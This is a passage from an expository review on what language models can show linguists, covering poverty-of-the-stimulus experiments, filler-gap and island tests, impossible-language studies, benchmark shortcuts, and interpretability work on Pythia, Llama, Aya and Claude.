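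One of their examples is the question "Who did Linda say Vinesh met?", which has a gap after "met" where the answer would go. Researchers found that networks gave a lower probability to words that wrongly filled such gaps. This suggests that the networks had learned a pattern in which sentences are possible, not just which words tend to appear next to each other.

However, capturing "modal structure" is a modest achievement. By Ladyman and Nefdt's account, even an Earth-centred astronomy captures some of it, because its regularities carry over to new observations. They place language models somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's models of the solar system, which is a favourable assessment of them as models but would be a serious criticism if they were meant as theories.

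### Instruments and proxies

A network can be useful to linguists even if it resembles nothing they study. Kodner and colleagues describe this role in their reply to Piantadosi's gravity example. If a physicist measures a force of 0.26 at a distance of 2, the combined equation gives α = 0.04, which is close to the 0 that the inverse-square law requires. The calculation shows which law fits better, but both candidates come from classical mechanics, so a network that did the fitting would be a tool for testing theories and not a theory.

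Linguists already use language models as instruments. Timkey and colleagues used them to test whether predictability explains why misleading sentences are hard to read. The models had to estimate predictability well enough, but they didn't have to be accurate accounts of how people read. It therefore mattered that the researchers tried hundreds of sets of surprisals (measures of how unpredictable each word is) instead of just one.

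A network can also stand in for a theory that is still too vague to yield numerical predictions. Suppose a linguist suspects that children learn English with general learning abilities and no innate knowledge of grammar. A transformer also starts without explicit rules of grammar, so the linguist can train one and see which patterns it acquires. The transformer may differ from children in many ways, as long as those differences don't affect the result.

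That condition is hard to meet. If the network fails to learn a pattern, a defender of the hypothesis can say that children have better general abilities than a transformer. If it succeeds after training on a thousand times as much language as a child hears, an opponent can say that the extra text explains the success. A proxy is therefore most informative when the linguist states beforehand which differences matter and removes as many of them as possible, for example by limiting the training text.

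According to Millière, the linguist Roni Katzir regards language models only as tools for prediction, not as models that could explain anything. Millière finds this too restrictive. When researchers control a network's architecture and training text to find out which conditions make learning possible, they are studying one system to reason about another, as scientists do with models. Millière makes this case mainly for networks designed to learn under childlike conditions, and considers it more controversial to treat them as models of adult competence. The disagreement with Katzir is therefore partly about which networks are meant. A small network trained on speech to children could be a model of a learner, even though a chat product that summarises a linguist's notes is just a tool.

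### Language models as linguists

People can also ask a chatbot to analyse language, which is more like consulting a colleague than reading an instrument. In early 2023, Piantadosi asked ChatGPT why "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is interesting. It answered that the sentence is grammatical but meaningless, and Piantadosi assumed this answer came mostly from its training text. When asked for ten more sentences of the same kind, it began with "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly" but soon produced "Black shiny kangaroos hop playfully", which is unlikely rather than meaningless. It had reproduced the structure of the original sentence but largely failed to reproduce its meaninglessness.

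Models have improved since then. Ladyman and Nefdt cite work by Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2025) to support the idea that language models might suggest new hypotheses to researchers. That work is on the models' "metalinguistic abilities", meaning their ability to reason about language as well as use it.

Elliot Murphy and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in 2025. Futrell and Mahowald quote them as holding that models "fail to capture fundamental principles of linguistic structure". One question from Murphy and colleagues was the "glart" puzzle, which ChatGPT and Claude answered well when Futrell and Mahowald retried it in 2026. Each of the five words in "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" could be a noun or a verb, which gives 32 ways to label them even before considering how they fit together. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, were not sure how to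 answer it themselves, because they couldn't tell from the question whether the verb takes an object or whether its subject pleases or is pleased.

Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues had intended. Its answer included the caveat that the analysis depended on "glart" working like English "please", since languages differ in how they arrange such verbs, as in English "I like" and Spanish "me gusta" (literally "it pleases me"). Futrell and Mahowald chose this question because it was one of the stranger ones, and they tested it informally, so the retest doesn't overturn the rest of Murphy and colleagues' results, though it does show how quickly a list of things that models can't do goes out of date.

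A model's success or failure at such puzzles doesn't settle whether it has a grammar, since most people speak their language perfectly well but would be baffled by them. Futrell and Mahowald suspect that a model may use quite different internal processes to answer questions about grammar and to write ordinary sentences. A chatbot that analysed Icelandic correctly wouldn't be a theory of Icelandic, just as a linguist who does so isn't one. Its analysis might be a contribution, though, if it was new and Icelandic speakers' judgements supported it.

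## What a machine learner can show about which languages can be learned, and how

A language model might do something that linguists thought no such system could do, even if it is neither a theory of English nor a good model of a child. It would then provide a how-possibly explanation, which is an account of how something could come about, whether or not it actually came about that way.

### Schelling's grid

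The economist Thomas Schelling published a well-known example in 1971. He placed two kinds of token on a grid and let each token move if too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. The threshold could be as low as a third, so a token with eight neighbours would stay where it was if three were of its own kind. Even then, the tokens tended to end up in large blocks of a single kind. When a token leaves a mixed area, the similar tokens that remain nearby have fewer neighbours of their own kind, and some of them then leave too.

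Schelling didn't try to show that the tokens resembled the residents of any real city, so the model can't explain why a particular neighbourhood is segregated. But it gave people a reason to doubt the widespread belief that segregation must come from strong racial preferences or systematic discrimination, though no reason to doubt that these are often the cause.

Suzuki and Sugawara think language models can do the same for linguistics. The belief that Schelling undermined has the form "Y is impossible without X", and one credible case of Y without X is enough to weaken it. Generative linguists often make such claims, for example that children could not learn certain parts of grammar without strong innate linguistic biases. If a model without those biases learned the same parts from similar evidence, linguists should become less confident of the claim, even if the model's internal workings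 did not resemble a child's.

The case has to be credible because a programmer can make almost anything happen on a computer. Suzuki and Sugawara borrow a comparison with realistic novels, which describe events that never happened but, as far as an informed reader can tell, could have. A network that learned agreement from text in which someone had labelled every subject would reveal little about children, who hear no labels. A result is more credible if several networks with different designs all learn the same thing, because it is less likely to be a quirk of one design.

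Kodner and colleagues object that two systems can behave alike but work differently. A digital clock and an analogue one may show the same time, but someone who has only seen inside the digital one would be wrong to conclude that the analogue one contains a chip. This is a good objection to treating GPT-4 as evidence of how people actually learn. It doesn't count against a how-possibly explanation, because the digital clock proves that a device can keep time without cogs.

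### The poverty of the stimulus in five steps

Hao sets out the poverty of the stimulus argument in a version by Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz. In simpler words, it goes like this:

1. Children learn their first language either from data alone or with the help of innate preparation.
2. A child who learned from data alone could never learn anything for which crucial evidence was missing.
3. Children do learn things for which they lack crucial evidence.
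4. Therefore children do not learn from data alone.
5. Therefore they have innate preparation.

The usual example is the yes/no question. English speakers turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into "Can the boy who is singing dance?" A child might instead conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front, which would give "*Is the boy who singing can dance?" For a simple sentence like "The boy can dance", both rules produce the same question. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that sentences that would distinguish the two rules make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children. Children over about four and a half nevertheless use the right rule consistently.

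According to Hao, a successful language model is meant to be a counterexample to step 2, because it learns the piece of grammar in question from data alone. Whether it is one depends on what "crucial evidence" means. If it means direct examples, such as questions containing two auxiliaries, then a model that learns the grammar without them refutes step 2. If it means any information that is enough for a learner, then step 2 is true by definition. The model's success would instead show that the text contained enough information, which is a reason to doubt step 3. Either way, the argument fails for that piece of grammar, as long as the model had no more evidence than a child has and no relevant preparation of its own.

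Kodner and colleagues argue that every model starts with some bias. Mathematical work on learning has shown that no method can learn every computable pattern from a feasible amount of data. A learner that succeeds quickly must therefore favour some patterns over others, whether or not its designers know which.

This rules out the claim that children need no innate preparation, but a model could still show that they don't need a particular kind. Futrell and Mahowald say that language models are evidence against the view that innate biases must be absolute and specific to language, not against innate biases in general. For example, a learner with an absolute bias would give rules about word order a probability of zero and could never adopt one. A learner with a softer bias might give such rules a starting probability of one in a thousand and could still reach the same grammar as the first learner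 from the same few sentences.

### Fillers, gaps and islands

The most detailed experiments on this question use sentences like "I know what the lion devoured yesterday". Here "what" is the thing that the lion devoured, so the usual place for the verb's object is empty. Linguists call "what" a filler and the empty place a gap. A filler without a gap is ungrammatical, and so is a gap without a filler:

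| | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| With a filler | I know what the lion devoured yesterday | *I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday |
| Without a filler | *I know that the lion devoured yesterday | I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday |

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2022), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, measured surprisal at the words that show whether there is a gap. A model that has learned the pattern should assign "yesterday" lower surprisal after "what the lion devoured" than after "that the lion devoured". If the surprisal is 6 bits in the first case and 10 bits in the second, the filler "what" has made the word 2⁴, or 16, times more probable. "The gazelle" should instead have higher surprisal after "what the lion devoured". Since each comparison uses the same word in two contexts, it doesn't matter how common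 the word is.

In tests, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two older recurrent networks had all learned the basic pattern that links a filler to its gap, and that the two can be many words apart. One of the recurrent networks had learned from 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, about as much language as an eight-year-old has heard.

The networks also did well on islands, which are parts of a sentence that can't contain a gap. One example is the subject of a clause, as in "*I know who the painting by fetched a high price". Islands are often cited as evidence for innate knowledge because the same ones appear in many languages and children rarely get any indication that such sentences are wrong. If a model has learned about islands, a filler earlier in the sentence should not affect its surprisal inside one. Wilcox and colleagues tested seven kinds and found that the networks had learned many of them. They took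 this as evidence against the poverty of the stimulus argument for this construction.

#### When a second gap rescues the first

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, replied that the networks had learned only the easy part. A gap inside an island becomes acceptable if there is another gap in the right place:

- *I know who Mary's talking to [gap] insulted John.
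- I know who Mary's talking to [gap] insulted [gap].

In the good sentence, Mary talked to someone, and her talking insulted that person. Linguists call the gap inside the island a parasitic gap because it depends on the other gap. Sentences with two parts joined by "and" behave similarly. "I know who Mary talked to yesterday and will insult tomorrow" is grammatical, with a gap in each part, but it becomes ungrammatical if "you" fills the second gap.

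In the examples that Lan and colleagues show, all four networks gave a higher probability to the ungrammatical continuation. But this test compares different words, and "you" is much more common than "tomorrow". Lan and colleagues therefore also used a fairer test, which measures whether a filler increases a network's preference for a gap. It did so in 69% to 98% of more than 6,000 sets of sentences with parasitic gaps, depending on the network, with GPT-3 doing best. For sentences with "and", the range was 90% to 99%. Lan and colleagues still count this as failure, because many of the errors were on simple sentences that people find easy to judge.

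They also retrained the Wikipedia network after adding thousands of sentences of both kinds to its training text. Its score rose from 77% to 100% on parasitic gaps and from 88% to 98% on the sentences with "and". They tentatively conclude that the network can learn these patterns but that ordinary text doesn't contain enough evidence for them. If so, the experiment supports the poverty of the stimulus argument.

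However, the added sentences came from the same small grammar as the test sentences, and most began with "I know who" and a name. Lan and colleagues kept certain word combinations out of the training text, but the text still contained the sentence pattern. The network may therefore have learned a template, in which case the result is little help in judging whether Wikipedia has enough evidence for the general rule.

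#### Better sentences and more models

Scores depend heavily on the choice of test. In the published version of Lan and colleagues' study, GPT-2 got 5.6% of parasitic gaps right when it had to give the grammatical word the higher probability, and 68.8% when a filler only had to shift its probabilities toward that word. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, reproduced both figures and then looked for faults in the sentences. They found, for example, that "John's talking to" can also mean "John is talking to". Removing such sentences raised the scores slightly, to 7.0% and 72.9%.

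They then tried ten new sets of clearer sentences, such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon". GPT-2 got six right on the strict test and eight on the lenient one. This suggests that awkward sentences explain some of GPT-2's errors, but ten sets is a very small sample. The new sentences also fill the gap with names like "Anna" where Lan and colleagues' example has "you". A name is usually less probable than "you", so the strict test would have become easier even for a model that had learned nothing about gaps.

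In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested eight models. The smallest had learned from about ten months' worth of a child's input and the largest, a version of Meta's LLaMA, from more than 800,000 years' worth. The researchers also tested a pattern that children seem to have almost no chance to learn by example. English speakers accept "Who did you say loves Sue?" and "Who did you say that Sue loves?" but not "*Who did you say that loves Sue?" A sample of 11,308 utterances to children contained no questions of the unacceptable kind and only two of the acceptable kind with "that", so a child who avoided whatever was rare would avoid both kinds.

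Every model except LLaMA overwhelmingly preferred the ungrammatical continuation, both here and with double gaps. Ziv and colleagues call their criterion extremely lenient because even a tiny preference for the right word counts as success. But it is also harsh in one respect, because it directly compares different words, the test on which GPT-2 had scored 5.6%. The results are good evidence that small models lack a strong grasp of these patterns, but weaker evidence that they have learned nothing about them.

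Recent commercial models do much better. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), which used the models' stated judgements instead of surprisal, reports near-perfect scores for GPT-4 on English parasitic gaps and strong scores on Norwegian ones. But GPT-4's training text is undisclosed and may well have included linguistics papers about parasitic gaps.

### Removing the evidence

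Yang and colleagues tested step 2 more directly by controlling what their models could learn from. They put together collections of 10, 30 and 50 million words, a range that covers most estimates of what children hear by the age of five. About three-quarters of the text was transcribed speech. They removed the sentences that would directly settle four classic puzzles, trained networks on the rest, and tested them on minimal pairs. For comparison, they trained a simple n-gram model that predicts each word from only the four words before it. Guessing would give 50%:

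| Puzzle | Example of the error | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | N-gram model, 50 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | *Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 68% | 72% | 61% |
| Yes/no questions | *Did the man who the boy see will leave? | 56% | 54% | 57% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | *The boy said the girl likes himself | 53% | 65% | 43% |
| "Wanna" | *Who do you wanna laugh? | 78% | 85% | 75% |

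Yang and colleagues point out that the transformers beat chance on all four puzzles after only 10 million words, and conclude that they can learn structural patterns from indirect evidence. But for yes/no questions, a score in the mid-fifties doesn't show that the transformer learned a structural rule, because the n-gram model did as well and can't keep track of a clause inside another clause. The results for "himself" and "herself" are stronger evidence, because the transformer improved with more text while the n-gram model stayed below chance.

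More text didn't help with questions either. After training on 100 million words with nothing removed, the transformer scored 52%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Children master these questions with perhaps half as much input or less, though the comparison is rough because researchers test children differently. Putting the direct examples back made no consistent difference to the models.

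Yang and colleagues also tested modified versions of a small transformer. They first trained one version on strings of matching brackets, to prepare it for nested structures. In another, they made the model's attention follow the grammatical structure of each sentence. In a third, they made it favour recent words early in training, to imitate a young child's limited memory. These changes improved its general grammar scores but didn't reliably help with the four puzzles. The experiment challenges the claim that innate syntax is the only route to this knowledge, but it also suggests that children have some advantage that nobody has yet built into a model.

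### Passing a test without learning the rule

The n-gram model's scores show that a test can easily mislead. *BLiMP* (2019), the paper that introduced the collection of minimal pairs, suggests that models' scores could provide indirect evidence about which knowledge has to be innate in people. That works only if a model needs the knowledge to score well, but a model can score well on BLiMP's agreement sentences by always making the verb agree with the leftmost noun.

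Agreement isn't the only weak spot. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) lists simple rules for many of BLiMP's other tests. One of them is to choose the sentence in which the number of words ending in "s" is even. This sounds absurd, but it works for pairs like these:

| Sentence | Words ending in "s" |
|---|---|
| The girls hurt themselves | 2 |
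| *The girls hurt herself | 1 |
| The girl hurt herself | 0 |
| *The girl hurt themselves | 1 |

Probably no network counts words in exactly this way, but networks do find shortcuts that nobody intended. Kodner and colleagues describe a four-choice test about pictures, on which guessing should give 25%. Models that saw only the answers got 52.9%. Models that also saw the picture and the question got 65.7%, so most of their apparent skill did not depend on the pictures.

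Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman, who helped create BLiMP, have argued that we can learn more from a model's successes than from its failures. One success shows that some network can do the task, while a failure may only reflect the limits of current technology. Kodner and colleagues reply that a success shows nothing unless the test can distinguish knowledge from a shortcut. A model that didn't learn the rule can't show that the rule is learnable, so this objection applies even to how-possibly explanations, which makes it stronger than the one about clocks.

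Shortcuts are a reason for better tests, though, and Kodner and colleagues don't claim that every successful model relies on shortcuts. Researchers can add sentences for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, or compare the same word in two contexts, as Wilcox and colleagues did. They can also check whether a model too simple to learn the rule passes the test, which would show that the test is too easy.

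### Impossible languages

Innate knowledge is also supposed to explain why some conceivable languages don't exist. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell, Mahowald and Christopher Potts, investigated whether language models have anything like this preference. As Ziv and colleagues describe the study, it trained GPT-2 on ordinary English and on altered versions of the same text, each of which followed a rule that no known language has. Ziv and colleagues illustrate several such alterations:

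| Alteration | Ordinary order | Altered order |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse everything after a marker | colourless green [marker] ideas sleep furiously | colourless green [marker] furiously sleep ideas |
| Reverse the whole sentence | colourless green [marker] ideas sleep furiously | furiously sleep ideas [marker] green colourless |
| Move a verb's marker a few words along | they were sleeping [marker] next to the colourless green ideas | they were sleeping next to the [marker] colourless green ideas |

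Kallini and colleagues measured how hard each version was to learn by tracking the model's perplexity during training. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, so a model with an average surprisal of 5 bits has a perplexity of 32. It is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. A version of the text is easier for the model if perplexity falls faster and further, and by this measure English was easier than the altered versions.

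Critics dispute how much this means. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers pointed out that GPT-2 did worst when the words of each sentence were in random order. Such text has no structure to learn, so it isn't really a language, possible or impossible. In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues add that the differences were minimal or absent for the altered versions that did have structure. Futrell and Mahowald maintain that every altered version was harder than English. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a consistent difference can still be small.

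#### Hunter's objection

In a 2025 reply, the linguist Tim Hunter raised a different objection, that Kallini and colleagues "do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones". A constituent is a group of words that behaves as a unit, such as "the colourless green ideas". Generative linguists claim that people learn rules about constituents rather than rules based on counting words, so a fair test has to compare how well a model learns each kind.

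In the altered version, the moving marker comes a fixed number of words after its usual place, which is a counting rule. In the ordinary version it comes immediately after the verb, which a learner can also describe without mentioning constituents. GPT-2 might learn the ordinary version more easily just because nearby words are easier to predict from. A better comparison would put the marker after a whole phrase of any length, so that the constituent rule sometimes covers a greater distance than the counting rule. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, accept that constituents matter here and note that Hunter has proposed new pairs of languages for testing them.

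#### Other languages, and English backwards

Kallini and Potts say that two later studies extended the comparison to more languages and reached similar conclusions. Ziv and colleagues reached a different conclusion after training a transformer on English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew and on altered versions of each. They found that an altered version was sometimes easier to learn than the original. If ease of learning explained why languages are as they are, we would expect each language to be easier to learn than at least its own altered versions. They allow that other things also shape languages, such as efficient communication and historical accident, but they find no support in their results for the idea that a general learner would favour real languages.

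Bolhuis and colleagues rely partly on experiments in which models did about as well on reversed text as on normal text, but reversed English is a poor test of whether a model is sensitive to structure. The probability of a two-word text is the probability of the first word times the probability of the second given the first, which equals the probability of the second word times the probability of the first given the second. The same holds for longer texts, so a perfect predictor would predict English equally well in either direction. Reversing a sentence also keeps the words of each constituent together.

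#### Does a model have to fail on impossible languages?

Bolhuis and colleagues think that models which learn impossible languages as well as real ones can't be evidence of how children learn. They say children can't acquire rules based on word order, while language models detect such rules easily. Futrell and Mahowald respond with a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which adults learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment to support their view, because a brain network that includes Broca's area, which is important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. Perhaps the adults solved those rules as a puzzle rather than learning them as a language. Raising children on an impossible language to settle the matter would be deeply unethical.

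The models' failure to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones matters more for some claims than for others. If a linguist says that children couldn't learn English questions without an innate rule about structure, a network that learns them without one is a counterexample, even if it would learn backwards English just as easily. But if someone says that general learning biases explain why no language has rules that depend on counting words, such rules must be harder for a network with those biases to learn. The experiments on impossible languages bear mainly on this second claim, and the evidence for it is mixed so far.

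Kallini and Potts propose using the mismatches. Researchers would start with languages that are clearly possible or clearly impossible, train models on matched pairs, and work out which biases explain the results. They would then change the models to separate the two groups better, for example by weakening their almost perfect memory for long stretches of text, and test them again. Eventually the models might help classify languages that linguists are unsure about. But if researchers adjust a model until it matches their own list of impossible languages, its classification of a new language may only reflect their assumptions. They could guard against this by holding back some of the clear cases for a final test.

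### Why the two sides talk past each other

Hao doubts that experiments like these can settle the dispute. Hao calls the two approaches incommensurable, a term from the philosophy of science meaning that they lack a common standard for judging evidence. Hao gives three reasons.

Nobody has drawn a clear line between learning from data and learning with innate preparation. Children use data, and networks have biases that come from their design. Even the random numbers a network starts with may help, since a larger network is more likely to contain a useful arrangement by chance.

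The two sides also mean different things by knowing a language. Generative linguists test whether a speaker judges a sentence to be well formed, while researchers who study language models usually test whether a model gives the better sentence of a pair a higher probability. This difference affects what a learner needs. Hearing correct sentences might lead a child to add rules, but it wouldn't obviously make the child abandon a wrong one. A language model can rank a pair correctly without abandoning the wrong pattern, as long as it gives that pattern a lower probability than the right one.

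Finally, Hao argues that the mistakes in these tests often come from a particular theory of learning. "*Will the subjects who act as controls will be paid?" is a natural mistake for a learner who forms questions by moving an auxiliary and picks the wrong one. Most language models don't move anything, so Hao sees no reason to expect this mistake from them. If they score the correct question higher, that may just be because it looks more like ordinary English.

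The results on questions count against this last point. If models preferred correct questions by default, Yang and colleagues' transformers should have done far better than 54%. Hao's other reasons are good criticisms of vague experiments, but researchers can address them. They can name the bias their model lacks instead of calling it a blank slate, and say whether they are testing judgements or rankings. That would not make everyone agree, but it would let linguists on either side work out what a result implies.

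### What a positive result would justify

Suppose a network learned from 30 million words of the kind children hear, with all the deciding examples removed, and then chose the right yes/no question 95% of the time, even on sentences where every known shortcut gives the wrong answer. A linguist could conclude that this much speech contains enough indirect evidence for a learner to form these questions correctly without a built-in rule about moving auxiliaries. The claim that children must have such a built-in rule would then be much harder to defend.

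Children might still have the rule. As Ziv and colleagues point out, an innate bias could be the better explanation if it also accounted for patterns found across languages. Evidence about how children learn would have to come from children, for instance from the mistakes they make.

A negative result would justify a weaker conclusion, because the network might be a poor learner. Lan and colleagues were right to check whether their network could succeed with richer text, though their check was too easy. If networks of many designs learned a pattern from rich text but consistently failed to learn it from a child-sized amount of text, step 3 of the poverty of the stimulus argument would have better support than it has ever had.

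These conclusions don't depend on who designed the network. Yang and colleagues used the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2, but they chose the training text, removed the relevant sentences and trained the models from scratch. OpenAI's own GPT-2 did much better on yes/no questions, at 79%, but it is weaker evidence about children because it learned from the equivalent of about 730 years of language, and OpenAI has never released the text for anyone to search.

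## From a model's internal workings to the human mind

A test score shows that a network preferred the right sentence, but not how it arrived at that preference. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network, and what they find is at first only a fact about that network. Researchers who study Meta's Llama can draw conclusions about English only if they have some reason to think that what they found comes from the language and not from Meta's engineering. To draw conclusions about English speakers, they also need a reason to think that people do something similar.

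### Finding information and changing it

At each layer, a transformer represents every token of a text as a long list of numbers. To test whether these lists distinguish singular from plural subjects, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand sentences, saves the list at the same point in each, and labels it "singular" or "plural". The researcher then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the numbers. If the probe also predicts correctly on new sentences, the lists contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

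A model might not use the information that can be found in its internal workings. Similarly, tyre wear shows roughly how far a car has travelled, but the car doesn't use this information to steer.

A causal intervention tests whether a model uses a particular part of its internal state. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and on "The key to the cabinet", copy part of the internal state from the first run into the second, and check whether "are" becomes more probable as the next word in the second run. If it does, and copying other parts has no such effect, the model probably uses that part to choose the verb.

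Copying a whole list would carry over everything else that differs between the two sentences. Researchers can instead change the list in a single direction:

new list = b + (s·a − b·a) a

Here b is the list from the sentence under test, s is the list from the other sentence, and a is a direction of length 1, which the method learns from examples. The product s·a measures how far s extends in that direction. For example, suppose the lists have two numbers each, with a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (5, 0) and s = (0, 10). Then s·a is 8 and b·a is 3, so the formula moves b by the difference, 5, in the direction of a, to (8, 4). The new list matches s in that direction and still matches b at right angles to it.

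### Seven constructions with a gap

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used this method to find out whether a model handles different kinds of gap in the same way. They studied seven constructions in which a filler such as "who" goes with a gap later in the sentence:

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
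|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him. |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him. |
| Main question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him? |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was... | The boy and the man liked him. |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy. |
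| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was... | That the man liked it... |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy. |

Most linguistic theories hold that these constructions share some underlying structure. If the model processes them alike, a direction learned from questions should also work on clefts. After the intervention, a model given "It was clear that the man liked" should respond as if the sentence still needed a gap, and give a full stop a higher probability than before.

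Boguraev and colleagues used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For each construction, they learned directions from 200 sentences and their gapped or gapless partners, then tested those directions on 400 other sentences (fewer for the two larger models). One control was subject-verb agreement, which links distant words but involves no gap. The other compared sentences like "Yesterday some man ran", which can end there, with "Yesterday some man liked", which needs an object. If the intervention merely made the model more likely to end a sentence, it would have worked on this control too.

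The directions carried over from some constructions to others. At every position tested in sentences with one clause, the effect was significantly larger for constructions with gaps than for either control. The controls matter because an interpretability method that is too flexible can find structure that isn't there, as Futrell and Mahowald warn.

The results also showed that a direction learned from sentences about people worked less well on sentences about things, even within one construction, although this distinction has no role in standard accounts of gaps. Boguraev and colleagues think the effect may resemble the "lexical boost" in psychology, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily if the two sentences share words. But switching from people to things usually means switching from "who" to "what", so the model may be responding to the word itself.

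The mechanism for common constructions also tended to carry over to rarer ones, with two notable exceptions. Little carried over from relative clauses, the most common of the seven constructions, or to topicalization, one of the rarer ones. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to grammatical differences between these constructions and the rest. That may be right, but the effect of frequency is still a hypothesis, because the study covered only seven constructions and the two exceptions were explained afterwards. All the sentences were also in English and came from templates.

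### One plural for many languages

Pythia comes from a non-profit, but outsiders can do the same kind of work on a company's model if they have its parameters. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined whether Meta's Llama-3-8B and Cohere's Aya-23-8B represent "plural" once for all languages or separately for each one. Over 90% of Llama's training text was English, while Cohere designed Aya for 23 languages.

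The researchers began with treebanks of those 23 languages, in which linguists had marked each word for grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense. For each concept in each language, they trained a probe on lists of numbers from the model's middle layer.

A single number in such a list rarely has one clear meaning. In a small model, earlier researchers found a number that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one thing, such as a plural noun.

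They then picked the 32 features that most influenced each probe and compared them across languages. The overlap between two languages, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number in either set, was as high as 50%, which means sharing about 21 of the 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy on Llama fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered accuracy almost as much, to 64%.

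These figures show what the probes relied on, which may not be what Llama relies on when it writes. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the text, so they also changed single features while Llama was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. This often turned present tense into past or a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, and rarely disturbed other grammatical categories. For some concepts, changing one feature was often not enough, and the researchers had to push features far beyond their normal values, which sometimes produced nonsense.

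A network with limited room saves space by storing one plural instead of 23. This is a simpler explanation for the shared "plural" than universal grammar, which a generative linguist might see in it. The experiment suggests that plurals in very different languages occur in similar enough contexts for a general-purpose learner to combine them. Brinkmann and colleagues caution that the shared concepts probably lean towards the way English handles them.

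### When a company studies its own model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model trained by their employer, Anthropic. In one experiment, they asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

The researchers first built a replacement model, which imitates Claude using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They used it to draw a graph of which features influenced which on the way to the answer. The graph suggested that Claude combines three things: the operation (find an opposite), the word to apply it to (small) and the language of the answer. Because the replacement model is only an imitation, they tested this finding by intervening in Claude itself.

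Each of the three could be changed without changing the others. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it had been prompted in. Swapping in features for "hot", also from English, produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language. But the first swap worked only with features at about four times their normal strength.

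Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only ten appeared in the simplified graphs for all three prompts, so the overlap looks smaller if one counts just the features that strongly influenced the answer. English also seemed to be the default, with more direct connections to the output than the other languages. In a broader comparison of paragraphs and their translations, Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

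Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are successes. They also found that when Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, but it had actually combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. A linguist who asks a chatbot why it chose "are" should therefore not take the answer as a description of what happened inside the model.

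Outsiders can check much less of this study than of the other two:

| Study | Who made the model | Can outsiders repeat the interventions? | Can they search the training text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boguraev and colleagues | EleutherAI, a non-profit | Yes | Yes |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Meta and Cohere | Yes | No |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Anthropic | No | No |

Anthropic published the method and interactive versions of the graphs, so readers can check whether the graphs support the descriptions. But nobody outside the company can run Claude with the "hot" features switched on, or look through the three-quarters of prompts that yielded little. The best outside check is to look for the same thing in a model that anyone can download. Brinkmann and colleagues had already found shared grammatical features in two such models.

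This agreement is also the best reason to think the finding applies to more than one product. Models from three companies share features between languages, including one model trained mostly on English, so a decision Anthropic made in building Claude is unlikely to explain it. But all three are transformers that learned from large collections of text, so the common cause could be the languages, the architecture or both. Researchers would have to train other kinds of network on the same text to separate these causes.

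### Trained on strings

Bolhuis and colleagues would not expect any amount of work on a model's internal workings to help explain the human mind. They call large language models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic models that analyse strings of words. They see little new in this approach, since Andrey Markov published a probabilistic analysis of the vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913. The human mind, they argue, has a recursive system that builds hierarchical structures of thought, and these structures determine what a sentence means. In their view, a language model may imitate human language, but it can never have the human capacity for language in its current probabilistic form.

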